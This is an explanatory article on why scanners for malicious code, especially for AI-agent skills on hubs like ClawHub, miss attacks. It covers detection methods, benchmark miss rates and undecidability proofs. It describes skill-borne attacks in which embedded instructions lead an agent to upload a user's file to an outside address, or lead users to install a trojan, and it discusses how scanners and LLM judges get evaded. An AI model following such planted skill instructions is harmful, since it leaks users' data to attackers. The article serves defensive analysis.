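# Why malware scanners keep missing code from attackers who adapt to them

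## What does a malware scanner decide, and what counts as a miss?

Malware is code, or a set of instructions, written to harm or exploit whoever runs it. A malware scanner inspects code and returns a verdict on it, usually before anyone runs the code. Antivirus programs on personal computers are the familiar kind. Mail services also scan attachments, app stores scan submissions, and some public registries scan the ready-made packages that strangers upload for programmers to use. Marketplaces for AI-agent add-ons are a more recent example.

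In all these places, the scanner blocks what it recognises as harmful and lets the rest through. Letting code through therefore means only that the scanner found too little evidence to justify blocking it. A miss, or false negative, occurs when the scanner lets malicious code through.

### Agents, skills and marketplaces

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands, reading files and calling online services. OpenClaw, for example, is an agent that runs on the user's own computer. Unless the user confines it, an attack through it can reach basically the entire system, as VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) puts it. (VirusTotal is a service that checks files against dozens of antivirus engines.)

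An agent skill is a package of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads to gain an ability. In the format the AI company Anthropic released in October 2025, a skill is a folder with one main text file and any scripts and reference documents the author adds. The agent loads skills in stages, according to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). It starts with only the name and description of each installed skill. If a task seems to call for one, the agent reads that skill's full instructions. These may direct it to other files or to a script, which it can run without reading first.

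Users find many of these skills in public marketplaces, or hubs, such as ClawHub, which serves OpenClaw. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and tests six scanners. It reports that another hub, SkillsMP, indexes over four million skill files and runs no scanner.

Yang and colleagues distinguish two channels through which a skill can do harm. An attacker can put a malicious script in the skill's folder (the code channel) or write harmful instructions into the text that the agent reads and follows (the instruction channel). In their example of the instruction channel, a skill for summarising spreadsheet data ends by telling the agent to upload the user's file to an outside address, supposedly for validation. The folder needs no malicious program, because the agent steals the file with tools it already has. *Exploring the Emerging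 Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) calls this "natural language malware" and notes that writing it takes no deep technical knowledge.

A case reported by VirusTotal falls somewhere between the two channels. A skill on ClawHub was presented as a Yahoo Finance tool. No antivirus engine flagged it, and it contained hardly any code to flag. Users who followed its setup instructions would download and run a program from elsewhere, and that program was a trojan.

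### From upload to execution

Suppose an attacker publishes the spreadsheet skill on ClawHub. Nearly anyone can, since OpenClaw requires only a sufficiently old account on the code-hosting site GitHub. ClawHub validates the name, version and files, then stores the release and starts its automated checks. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing* guide, a new release may stay out of the normal install pages until those checks finish. OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* explains that each published version is a fixed record. A verdict therefore applies to one exact set of files and does not cover anything the skill later fetches from the internet.

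Under ClawHub's first arrangement, which OpenClaw announced and The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reported in February 2026, ClawHub automatically approved skills with a "benign" verdict, left suspicious ones available with a warning label, and blocked downloads of malicious ones. Its audit now combines scanners from NVIDIA and Tencent with its own review system, and OpenClaw's *Security Audits* page lists four main results: Pass, Review, Warn and Malicious. Only "Malicious" comes with a flat instruction not to install. Under the policy in OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, moderators can lift a hold that turns out to rest on a false alarm.

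Suppose the spreadsheet skill gets a Pass. A user installs it, the agent reads its instructions, and at the next spreadsheet task the agent sends the user's file to the attacker. The scanner plays no part after the Pass. The agent acts with whatever access the user gave it, and the Pass does not restrict that access. OpenClaw told users in the February announcement that a clean scan does not make a skill safe.

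The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported an example of such a miss in *专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), citing findings by the security firm AIR Security about malicious copies of popular skills. The copies kept the original functions, so users had little reason to suspect them. On 26 November 2026, one was still on the marketplace skills.sh and had passed three independent scans.

### How scanners reach a verdict

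The oldest method is the signature, a fingerprint of known malware. It may be a hash (a short number computed from the whole file) or a pattern of bytes or text that recurs across related samples. ClawHub's February arrangement began with a hash lookup in VirusTotal's database. Signatures are quick and rarely flag harmless files, but a hash matches only identical copies of a file.

Hand-written rules look for suspicious features instead of known files. skillscan-security, one of the scanners that Yang and colleagues tested, has rules for combinations of actions, such as reading a secret and communicating over the network. It also scores words like "ignore" and "instructions" when they appear together. Rules can catch new malware if it does something the rule writer anticipated. They can also flag harmless code, as when the same scanner labeled an ordinary JavaScript function declaration as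 dynamic code execution.

A trained classifier relies on statistical patterns learned from examples instead of rules written by a person. Its developers give a learning algorithm many files labeled "malicious" or "harmless", and the algorithm works out which measurable features go with each label. These features may include the functions a program imports, the layout of the file, or the raw bytes. The classifier then gives each new file a score that roughly measures how much the file resembles the malicious examples.

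An LLM judge is a language model that reads the code or instructions and reports whether they look malicious. It is the only one of these methods that is much use against harmful instructions written in plain language, because it can compare what a skill is supposed to do with what its text tells the agent to do. Implementations differ a good deal. Cisco's skill-scanner puts the skill's contents into one prompt and asks the model for a list of findings with severity grades. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard sends an agent through the files in three stages, the last of which discards findings that look like false alarms.

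Signatures, rules, classifiers and LLM judges usually rely on static analysis, which examines code without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the code in a controlled environment and records its effects, such as the files it opens, the programs it starts and the addresses it contacts. It takes longer and captures only what the code does during that run. Marketplaces don't necessarily use it. According to a verdict page for ClawHub's *Skill Publish* (2026), ClawScan, ClawHub's own review system, does not execute the skill.

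Real scanners mix these methods. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) describes Cisco's tool as combining signatures, inspection of source code and bytecode, static behavioural analysis and an optional LLM. How a scanner combines these parts matters as much as which ones it uses. Cisco's LLM can add findings or raise their severity but cannot remove a finding that the rules produced, so switching it on can add false alarms but not remove them. NVIDIA's skillspector has a second LLM pass that discards findings it cannot confirm, which can remove correct findings as well as false alarms.

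### Four outcomes and a threshold

A yes-or-no verdict on a file has four possible outcomes. The scanner can flag malicious code (a true positive) or pass it (a miss, or false negative), and it can flag harmless code (a false alarm, or false positive) or pass it (a true negative). The miss rate is the share of malicious samples in a stated set that the scanner passes. Many papers instead report recall, which is one minus the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless samples that the scanner flags.

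Many scanners produce a score first and turn it into a verdict by means of a threshold. Take an invented detector that gives each file a score from 0 to 100 and flags everything at or above the threshold. Its operator runs it on 1,000 malicious and 9,000 harmless files, and tries two settings:

| | Threshold 80 | Threshold 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files flagged | 850 | 970 |
| Malicious files passed (misses) | 150 | 30 |
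| Harmless files flagged (false alarms) | 45 | 720 |
| Harmless files passed | 8,955 | 8,280 |
| Miss rate | 15% | 3% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.5% | 8% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 50 catches 120 more malicious files but also flags 675 more harmless ones, or between five and six extra false alarms for each extra catch. Changing the threshold doesn't change the scores, and because some harmless files score higher than some malicious ones, any threshold will misclassify some files. Lowering both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate requires a detector that separates the two groups better.

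Evans points out in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that a detector can avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing, or avoid all misses by flagging everything. Vendors work between these extremes, and so do the scanners for skills. In the benchmark *MalSkillBench* (2026), one scanner caught 98.4% of malicious skills but flagged 937 of 4,000 harmless ones, while VirusTotal flagged only 4 harmless skills but caught 21.6% of the malicious ones.

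The base rate is the share of scanned items that are malicious. In the invented example, it is 10%. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed 76 malicious skills in a collection of 3,984, just under 2%, but they had not had time to review everything their tools flagged. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate need not change with the base rate, but the proportion of alarms that are false rises as malware gets rarer.

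### What the count depends on

These definitions look crisp, but somebody has to decide which verdicts amount to a block and which samples are really malicious.

A scanner can detect an attack and still fail to block it. Cisco's skill-scanner blocks a skill only if at least one finding is graded "high" or "critical". Yang and colleagues examined 200 misses by this scanner with its LLM switched on, using three different models. In 119 of them, the scanner had found the malicious behaviour but graded it too low to trigger a block. These are still misses for a user who relies on the scanner to block attacks. Scans can also end in an error, as skillscan-security's did on 53 of the 1,477 skills in the test. Yang and colleagues left such cases out of their rates, which is reasonable in a study, but a marketplace has to either admit the skill or hold it back.

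It is hard to decide what is malicious. Evans mentions a program that replaces the advertisements in web pages, which could be malware, an ad blocker the owner wants, or a trade-off the owner knowingly accepted. Yang and colleagues classify skills by the author's intent and by possible harm. They call a skill "risky" if it is well-intentioned but does something dangerous, and "suspicious" if they cannot determine the intent. When they applied this scheme to 157 skills that another team had confirmed as malicious, they agreed that 95 were malicious and judged 34 to be benign. Because careful reviewers can disagree this much, a miss rate means little without the samples and labels used to calculate it.

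### Ordinary and adaptive attackers

An ordinary attacker ships the same thing to everyone and relies on volume. VirusTotal traced 314 malicious skills to a single ClawHub account. Their advertised uses varied, but they all told the user, in similar ways, to download and run outside code. Some attackers make even less effort. Many of the skills that *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) flagged openly used words like "malicious" or "stealer". The study also found 82 skills that wrapped the payload, the part that does the harm, in functions that looked legitimate.

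An adaptive attacker knows the defence or can query it, and changes the attack until it passes. An attacker who hides a payload well is not necessarily adaptive, because they may never have checked it against a scanner. The three passes on skills.sh do not show that anyone tested the skill beforehand. Nobody had ever submitted the malicious files to VirusTotal, so a lookup there would have found no record of them. Test collections consist largely of malware that someone has already caught or that researchers built to a pattern, so a miss rate measured on one is weak evidence of how often a scanner would miss code from an attacker who keeps revising it.

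### The argument, step by step

A system can also limit what any code can do, good or bad, instead of trying to recognise bad code. Evans describes a simple version that redirects every file a program writes into a shadow copy and destroys the copy when the program ends. A virus then cannot infect any lasting file, even if nobody identifies it as a virus. But a useful program cannot save its work either, so practical limits have to be more selective. Sandboxes take this approach, as does least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires.

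The case against relying on scanners alone runs as follows.

1. A scanner lets through whatever it does not recognise as harmful, and code that gets through runs with whatever access its user or agent gives it.
2. No scanner can give the right answer for every program. False alarms are costly, so operators choose thresholds that leave some misses.
3. An attacker who can test code against the scanner can keep changing it until it passes. The miss rate against such an attacker is higher than the rate on malware collected from others.
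4. Attackers can also disguise code from tools that read it, and can make it behave well while a tool watches it run.
5. Scanners rely on knowledge of past malware, and malware changes, so a scanner that nobody updates misses more as time passes.
6. Software brings other software with it. Every outside package in the chain is one more chance for a miss.
7. An AI agent with broad access can turn a single miss into a ruinous loss.
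8. A better scanner therefore makes harmful events rarer but sets no limit on how bad the worst one can be. That limit has to come from restrictions that hold whatever the verdict was.

The claim that no scanner is always right has a mathematical proof, but the claims about attackers, ageing and dependencies depend on measurement and could turn out weaker than they look. If few attackers bother to adapt, the third step of the argument would matter much less in practice. The conclusion would still hold, because it requires only that some misses remain and that one of them can do serious harm. The conclusion is most vulnerable at the seventh step, because if agents ran with little access, a miss would usually be a nuisance and scanning alone might be good enough.

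## Can any scanner catch all malicious code?

Fred Cohen, who gave computer viruses their first formal treatment, proved in 1984 that no program can correctly sort all other programs into viruses and non-viruses. Every scanner must therefore get some programs wrong, either by missing viruses or by flagging harmless programs. This is slightly weaker than proving that every scanner must miss some malware, since a scanner could catch every virus if it also flagged harmless programs.

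### Cohen's contradiction

Cohen worked with viruses because he could define them exactly. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly a changed one. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) had already set out the proof, which starts by assuming that a perfect detector, D, exists. Given the text of any program, D always finishes and returns "virus" if the program is a virus and "not a virus" if it isn't.

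Cohen then describes a program called CV, for "contradictory virus", which can run D. When someone starts CV, it takes these steps:

1. It runs D on CV's own text.
2. If D returns "virus", CV infects nothing and goes on to some innocent task.
3. If D returns "not a virus", CV infects another program.

| D's verdict on CV | What CV then does | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Virus | Infects nothing | Not a virus |
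| Not a virus | Infects another program | Virus |

D is wrong about CV either way, so D is not perfect. The argument applies however D works, whether it uses a list of signatures, a trained classifier or an LLM judge, as long as D is a program that always gives the same answer to the same input. Adding a special rule for CV doesn't help, because the improved detector is a new program and someone can build a new CV around it.

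This argument has a small gap, because D might itself be a virus. CV would then infect something just by running D, and the verdict "virus" would be correct. *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis* (Selçuk, Orhan and Batur) credits Franz Steinparz with noticing this. The contradiction therefore rules out only detectors that are not viruses themselves. Cohen gave a more formal proof in 1989, which relies on an older result about whether programs ever stop.

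### From halting to viruses

The halting problem is to determine whether a program will eventually finish or run forever. Running the program isn't enough to find out, because a program that is still going after a million steps may stop at the next one. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer correctly in every case. His argument has the same structure as Cohen's. He imagined a program that runs the supposed halting tester on itself, then loops forever if the tester returns "halts" and stops if it returns "runs forever".

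Evans shows that a perfect virus detector would solve the halting problem. For any program P, we can build a new program that runs P and then infects a file. This new program is a virus if P halts, but never reaches the infection step if P runs forever. A perfect detector could therefore be used to determine whether P halts. No program can do that for every P, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

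The argument needs one repair. P may itself be a virus that infects a file and then runs forever. The detector would rightly return "virus", and anyone using the verdict to settle the halting question would wrongly conclude that P halts. Evans therefore edits P first, redirecting its writes to the shadow copy described earlier. The edited P halts exactly when the original does, but only the infection step at the end can now infect a lasting file, so a verdict of "virus" again means that P halts. (The formula printed in the essay has a stray "not" in front of the detector's verdict.)

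Evans's program computes something and then infects a file. Unlike CV, it does not contain the detector or react to it. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture about whole numbers and infect a file if it finds one. It is a virus only if the conjecture is false, so a perfect detector would have to settle the conjecture.

The same limit applies to behavior other than infection. H. G. Rice proved in 1953 that for any property of what programs do, if some programs have it and others lack it, no program can decide correctly in every case whether a given program has it. A scanner therefore cannot always tell whether a program sends the user's passwords to a stranger, just as it cannot always tell whether a program infects a file.

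Rice's theorem applies to what a program does, not to its text, so a scanner can still determine whether a file contains a certain phrase. Questions with a built-in time limit are also decidable. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, give the example of whether a program finishes within 100 steps. The program can read at most 100 symbols of input in that time, so a checker can try every possible input of that length.

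### One virus that no detector gets right

Cohen's theorem shows that every detector gets some program wrong, but another detector may get that program right. Cohen wrote that for any particular virus, there is a scheme that can detect it. His sample virus carries a fixed marker in its first line, so a check for that marker stops it until someone changes the marker. An antivirus company might therefore hope to write a faultless detector for each virus as it appears.

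David Chess and Steve White showed in 2000 that for some viruses even this is impossible. As Selçuk and colleagues explain it, Chess and White's virus, W, changes its own code as it spreads. The code that can change includes a test that each copy runs on itself, and the copy spreads only if the test returns "false". For any proposed detector for W, one possible variant of W uses that detector as its test. If the detector flags this variant, the variant doesn't spread, so the detector has raised a false alarm. If the detector passes it, the variant spreads and the detector has missed it.

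The difference from Cohen's result lies in what comes first:

- Cohen: for every detector, there is a program that it misjudges.
- Chess and White: there is a virus such that every detector misjudges some variant of it.

An attacker has to build CV around a particular detector, but W can exist before any detector for it, and every later detector will still misjudge whether some program is infected with W, even if its makers have a sample of W and understand it completely. Chess and White also showed that this holds for an easier task, in which the detector has to be right only about programs infected with W and programs with no infection, and can return any answer on programs infected only with other viruses.

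This result depends heavily on the requirement that the detector make no errors. If some part of W stays the same from copy to copy, a scanner that flags everything containing that part will catch every copy that spreads. Its only mistakes will be false alarms, mostly about copies of W that don't spread, which few people would mind losing.

### An error need not be a miss

The theorems show that a detector that always gives an answer must misclassify some program, but they don't establish whether it passes malicious code or flags harmless code. For example, a detector that flags everything misses no malicious code. When it runs on CV, it returns "virus", so CV infects nothing and the result is a false alarm. CV helps an attacker only if the detector passes it.

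Any detector that always gives an answer misjudges infinitely many programs. If it misjudged only finitely many, its makers could add a list of corrections and obtain a perfect detector, which is impossible. A detector that never misses malicious code must flag infinitely many harmless programs, and one that never raises a false alarm must pass infinitely many malicious ones. Misses are therefore mathematically unavoidable for a scanner that has to let every harmless program run, but not for every scanner.

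A scanner can avoid all misses if it is allowed to reject some useful programs. Hamlen and colleagues call this conservative approximation. Suppose the rule is that a program must eventually finish. No checker can decide this for all programs, but a checker can accept only those that finish within 100 steps. It will never accept an endless program, but it will also reject a program that finishes at step 101.

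Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* describes a more practical example, proof-carrying code. The program's author supplies a proof that the program obeys a stated rule, and the user's computer checks the proof before running the program. If the checker is sound, it blocks every program that breaks the rule, but it also blocks harmless programs that come without a proof.

Public marketplaces, by contrast, accept code from nearly anyone, without proofs and in languages that can express any computation, and users expect most of it to run. A scanner that never missed malicious code would have to reject a great deal of harmless code, probably so much that few people would use the marketplace. That last prediction is a judgment about what users will tolerate and does not follow from a theorem.

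A detector can also avoid being wrong by returning "don't know", but then someone has to decide whether to run the program, and they may decide wrongly.

The theorems also don't show how often errors occur. A detector can be wrong about infinitely many possible programs and still be right about nearly all the files that people encounter. *The real reason why malware detection is hard—and underestimated* (2022), an article by an analyst at the antivirus company G DATA, notes that a program could answer 99.9999% of cases correctly and the problem would still be undecidable, because no program gets every case right. The article compares malware detection with planning delivery routes, which is also very hard in theory but has solutions that are good enough for parcel companies. It acknowledges that malware authors look for files that scanners get wrong, whereas people who order parcels don't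 choose their addresses to confuse the route planner.

### Do the theorems apply to real computers and real malware?

Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, and real computers have a finite amount. A program on a real computer can pass through only so many states before it either halts or returns to an earlier state and starts going in circles. In principle, a checker could run it for as many steps as there are states and see which happens. Evans works out the number for a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, which is tiny. It has 2<sup>131,072</sup> possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits. (The essay gives 81 digits, which is a slip.)

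Spinellis, a computer scientist at the Athens University of Economics and Business, studied the more realistic problem of recognising the descendants of one known virus of limited length. He proved that doing this reliably is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. A quick method for one such problem would give a quick method for all of them.

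The proof connects virus detection to satisfiability, a problem already known to be NP-complete. Satisfiability asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Spinellis's imaginary virus carries a formula, a counter that starts at zero and a flag that starts as false. Each time the virus copies itself, it reads the binary digits of the counter as a choice of true and false, tests the formula on that choice, sets the flag to true if the formula comes out true, and adds one to the counter. For his example, "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀", the generations go like this:

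| Counter | x₀ | x₁ | Formula | Flag afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false | false |
| 1 | true | false | false | false |
| 2 | false | true | true | true |
| 3 | true | true | false | true |

With N variables, the virus has tried every combination by the time its counter reaches 2<sup>N</sup>. A program with the counter at 2<sup>N</sup> and the flag set to true is a descendant of the virus only if some combination satisfied the formula. A detector that was both fast and always right about such programs would therefore solve satisfiability quickly.

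Spinellis also describes a simpler method, in which a scanner reports any program that contains this virus's copying routine, whatever its flag and counter. This takes time proportional to the length of the file. It would sometimes report a program that could not have descended from the virus, but Spinellis thinks users would probably tolerate this. Finite memory therefore makes the task possible, though it may take impractically long in the worst cases, and accepting a few false alarms can make it quick.

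Another objection is that programs like CV have little practical relevance, because hardly any real malware runs a scanner on itself. This is fair as far as CV goes. Undecidable problems often have useful partial solutions. Selçuk and colleagues describe a tool, developed by Christodorescu and colleagues, that compares code with hand-written templates of malicious behaviour. Although the general matching problem is undecidable, the tool recognised all 14 variants of the email worms Netsky and Bagle in its test. It missed the seven variants of a third worm, Sober, because the prototype couldn't handle certain library calls, a limitation unrelated to undecidability. It raised no false alarms on the harmless programs it managed to analyse, about 98% of the sample. The test was small, with 21 variants of three worms, but it shows that undecidability doesn't make detection hopeless.

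The objection is weaker against the halting reduction, where the program only computes something and then acts. Malware that waits for a date or a command before doing harm has the same structure, and finding every such trigger is also undecidable. Most real triggers are presumably much simpler than those in the proofs, so how often scanners miss them is an empirical question.

The objection about the meaning of "malicious" is harder to answer. Cohen describes a harmless virus that, with the user's permission, compresses other programs and attaches itself to each one so that it can unpack them when they run. He estimates that it could save more than half the space those programs take up. A compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, also counts as a virus under his definition if it compiles a new version of itself. A perfect virus detector would be correct to flag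 both programs, but flagging them would benefit no one.

A definition closer to what people mean by "malicious" would make detection harder still. Suppose a program copies a folder to a remote server. This is what someone who installed it as a backup tool wanted, but it is theft if the user didn't know about the copying. Both users may have the same file, so a scanner that examines only the file must be wrong for one of them, however much computing power it has. A scanner can also use the program's description to learn what the author claims it does, but not what a particular user understood and accepted.

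A definition at the opposite extreme would count all code as malicious. Bergstra and Ponse (2004) point out in *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* that a tool that flags everything would then always be right, and Cohen's contradiction would disappear. His result requires that some programs be safe to run.

### Confining a program instead of judging it

To be right, a scanner has to determine, before a program runs, what the program might ever do. A mechanism that changes or confines the program can work without that information. Evans, for example, applies his shadow copy to every program without first determining which ones are viruses.

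Bergstra and Ponse trace Cohen's difficulty to forecasting. In their version of his argument, a program runs a forecasting tool, stops if the tool reports a hazard, and does something hazardous if it reports none. The program does the opposite of what the tool predicts, so neither prediction can be right. Bergstra and Ponse replace the forecast with a test. The system provisionally tries one course of action and keeps the result if the course finishes or calls an outside system without anything hazardous happening. If a hazard comes up, the system goes back and takes a fallback course instead.

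Bergstra and Ponse prove that such a test can always give a correct answer for "regular" behaviours, which a finite set of equations can describe. The guarantee fails if the program has unlimited memory or if running forever counts as a hazard. It also doesn't cover anything after the first outside call, which the test treats as beyond its control. "Bypass" therefore somewhat overstates the result, though restricting the test to simpler programs does avoid the theorem.

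Schneider studies monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule, rather than forecasting what it will do. One of his example rules is that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor switches to "file read", where it allows everything except sending. Such a monitor would stop the spreadsheet skill from uploading the user's data without anyone having to decide whether the skill was malicious. It would also stop a harmless skill from emailing the user a summary of a file.

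Schneider proves that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing must never happen. A violation of such a rule shows up after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can undo it. A promise that users will eventually get access to a service is not a safety property, because however long someone has waited, access may still come. A general ban on leaking information isn't one either, because whether a program's output reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have done had the secret been different, and a monitor observes only the current run. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as no sending after reading, but this will also block some harmless programs.

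A monitor can enforce even a safety property only if it sees every relevant step, can stop the program, and is protected from tampering by the program. Seeing every relevant step may be the hardest of these. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside it, and the rule has to cover them all.

Hamlen and colleagues class standard virus scanners as mechanisms that accept or reject a program before it runs, and show that such mechanisms can enforce only rules whose violation is decidable. For example, no scanner can determine for every program whether it will ever write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts, because that would solve the halting problem. A monitor can enforce a rule against such writes by stopping the program when it is about to make one.

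Running a program in a test environment before release does not avoid the limit. Hamlen and colleagues use "static analysis" more broadly than usual, to include any method that simulates a program for a limited time and then returns yes or no. Their result depends on whether the mechanism is still present when the program does its real work. Monitors that run alongside a program usually slow it down and may stop it halfway through a job, leaving someone to undo the first half.

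They also study rewriters, which alter a program before it runs. The new program must obey the rule, and if the original already did, the new one must behave in an equivalent way. Rewriters can enforce some rules that no monitor can. Suppose an administrator wants to hide the existence of a secret file from untrusted programs. Detecting a violation would mean comparing what a program does with what it would have done if the file weren't there. A rewriter can instead change the program so that any list of files it requests leaves out the secret one. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer detect it. Hamlen and colleagues prove that there are also rules no rewriter can enforce.

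These results are compatible with Cohen's argument that precise detection by behaviour is also undecidable. His argument concerns telling a virus's use of a system from a legitimate one when both request the same services. Schneider's monitor doesn't make that distinction, because it stops actions that were forbidden in advance, whichever program attempts them. Cohen did think that confinement could work, but the only policy he considered provably safe was complete isolation, with no sharing of programs or data across boundaries. He thought this unacceptable for anyone who wants to benefit from other people's work. Monitors and rewriters allow less drastic rules.

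Evans sees no theoretical reason why a mechanism that watches and disrupts behaviour could not be perfect. The difficulty, according to Evans, is that someone still has to define malicious behaviour precisely enough to prevent the harm without preventing useful work. For example, a rule that lets an invoicing program email a company's customers also lets a malicious copy of that program email them.

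## How much do scanners miss, and why are they not made stricter?

A scanner can look nearly perfect when tested on known malware. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues built three detectors for the most serious problems. Each caught at least 90% of the team's 76 confirmed malicious skills, and none flagged any of 100 popular skills.

These are strong results, but the team had found the 76 by checking skills that its own tools had flagged, so they could not include a skill that all of those tools had missed. Other collections of real malware have a milder form of the same problem. They include a sample only after someone has identified it as malicious, so they omit malware that everyone has missed.

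### Miss rates on larger collections

Most scanners do much worse on larger and more varied collections, even when nobody has adapted the skills to evade them. *MalSkillBench* contains 3,944 malicious skills, of which 703 were recovered from public sources, 27 came from the test suites of existing scanners, and 3,214 were generated with a language model. An agent ran each generated skill in a closed environment, and the skill was kept only if system records or a second language model confirmed the attack. For harmless examples, *MalSkillBench* took 4,000 skills from ClawHub, starting with the most downloaded.

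| Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged (of 4,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with LLM | 1.6% | 937 |
| Cisco skill-scanner, with LLM | 7.3% | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 13.4% | 620 |
| skillscan-security | 16.0% | 2,542 |
| Cisco skill-scanner, rules only | 64.4% | 384 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 71.3% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | 78.4% | 4 |

Scanners that miss little tend to raise many false alarms, but some scanners are worse than others on both measures. For example, skillscan-security missed more than AI-Infra-Guard and flagged four times as many harmless skills.

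In the abstract, the Sentry scanner's 98.4% recall applies only to malicious code, but in the detailed results it covers the whole benchmark. Sentry's recall was 99.8% for malicious code and 97.6% for malicious instructions. Other scanners had more trouble with instructions. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the skills with malicious code and 74.8% of those with malicious instructions. It caught only 35.8% of attacks that slipped biased or false content into the agent's answers.

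*MalSkillBench* also tested five scanners built for software packages. Datadog's GuardDog flagged only 49 harmless skills but missed 84.6% of the malicious ones. Microsoft's OSSGadget missed only 2.7% but flagged 3,587 harmless skills. These figures don't show how well either tool works on packages, its intended use. Defences against prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model reads) had similar trouble. One of them, Attention Tracker, flagged every skill in the benchmark, so it caught all the malicious skills but didn't distinguish them from harmless ones.

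Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on skills from seven datasets. They give the total as 1,147 skills in their abstract, but the datasets they list add up to 1,477 (886 malicious and 591 harmless). The rates given here are for the larger set. They ranked the scanners by F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are real. Skill-vetter, a set of written review instructions that a coding agent follows, ranked first. Running on the open-weight model Qwen3.6, it missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones.

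No skill hub uses skill-vetter. Cisco's scanner was the best of those that hubs use. With the same model, it missed 4.9% of malicious skills but flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. ClawHub's own rule engine never flagged a harmless skill but missed 92.6% of the malicious ones.

### The same scanner on different samples

Miss rates vary too much from test to test to quote a single figure for each scanner. Four studies have tested Cisco's scanner without its LLM. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is one of them. It pools 13 public collections and is a separate project from *MalSkillBench*.

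| Test of Cisco's scanner without its LLM | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 9% | 55% |
| Yang and colleagues | 63.9% | 12.0% |
| *MalSkillBench* | 64.4% | 9.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | 97.5% | 1.1% |

Some of this spread comes from how each team ran the test. Wang and colleagues gave the scanner only each skill's main text, without any accompanying scripts, and kept the scanner's usual rule for blocking. For some scanners, *The Devil Wears Markdown* counted a skill as malicious if the number of alerts reached a threshold chosen on separate samples, which might explain why so many harmless skills failed. That test was also small, with 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills.

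The choice of samples matters at least as much. Yang and colleagues later ran skill-vetter on SkillSafetyBench, a collection they had not used before. With Qwen3.6, skill-vetter had previously missed 7.0% of malicious skills, but it now missed about 109 of 154, or 71%. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it missed about 52. Nobody had written those skills with skill-vetter in mind, so the 7.0% is better understood as a result for one mixture of datasets than as a property of the scanner.

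VirusTotal's results changed in the opposite direction. It missed only 12.1% of the 703 skills that *MalSkillBench* collected from public sources. Nearly 87% of these skills deliver malware through a download or an installed program, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of that group. It caught 3 of the 33 that stole credentials. *MalSkillBench* treats the result on public samples as misleading because they cover so few kinds of attack. That objection is fair for ranking scanners, but the 12.1% may be more useful than the 78.4% to someone who worries mainly about mass-produced attacks already in circulation. Even so, the 12.1% is probably too low, because the search for samples started from public reports of malicious skills, and skills that nobody had noticed were less likely to be included.

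Changing the samples can also raise false alarms while leaving misses nearly unchanged. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in each skill. When they split all the skills randomly between training and testing, it flagged 9.4% of the harmless ones. When they tested it on three collections not used in training, it still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. It had apparently learned what harmless skills looked like in its training collections and treated unfamiliar ones as malicious. One collection accounted for 293 of the 340 false alarms.

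An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same files. Yang and colleagues scanned each skill three times. On one set of skills from public marketplaces, AI-Infra-Guard's verdict changed at least once for 64.3% of the skills, and skillspector's for 57.4%. The overall scores changed much less, because changes in one direction largely offset changes in the other. A user who scans a skill once can't tell whether a second scan would agree.

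### Threats that a scanner noticed and let through

Yang and colleagues examined the reports and logs behind 3,178 misses. They counted each combination of scanner, mode and model separately, so the same skill may appear several times.

Scanners that use only rules accounted for 1,935 of these misses. In 1,120 of them, the harmful behaviour matched none of the rules. For example, one weather skill also gave an outsider a way to log in to the user's computer. NVIDIA's skillspector had a rule that caught this, but Cisco's scanner did not. In another 482 cases, the attack was in plain language, which scanners can hardly interpret using rules. In a further 310, the scanner's findings were too minor or too few to trigger a block.

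LLM-based scanners had 1,243 misses, and the pattern was quite different:

| Scanner | Noticed but graded too low | Noticed, then dismissed | Not noticed | Wrong label in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco skill-scanner | 119 | none | 66 | 15 |
| skillspector | 203 | 109 | 134 | 8 |
| skill-vetter | none | 151 | 16 | 10 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 28 | 324 | 47 | 13 |

In 934 cases, about three-quarters of the total, the scanner found evidence against the skill but let it through anyway. For skillspector, "dismissed" means its rules alone would have blocked the skill, but its later LLM review let it through.

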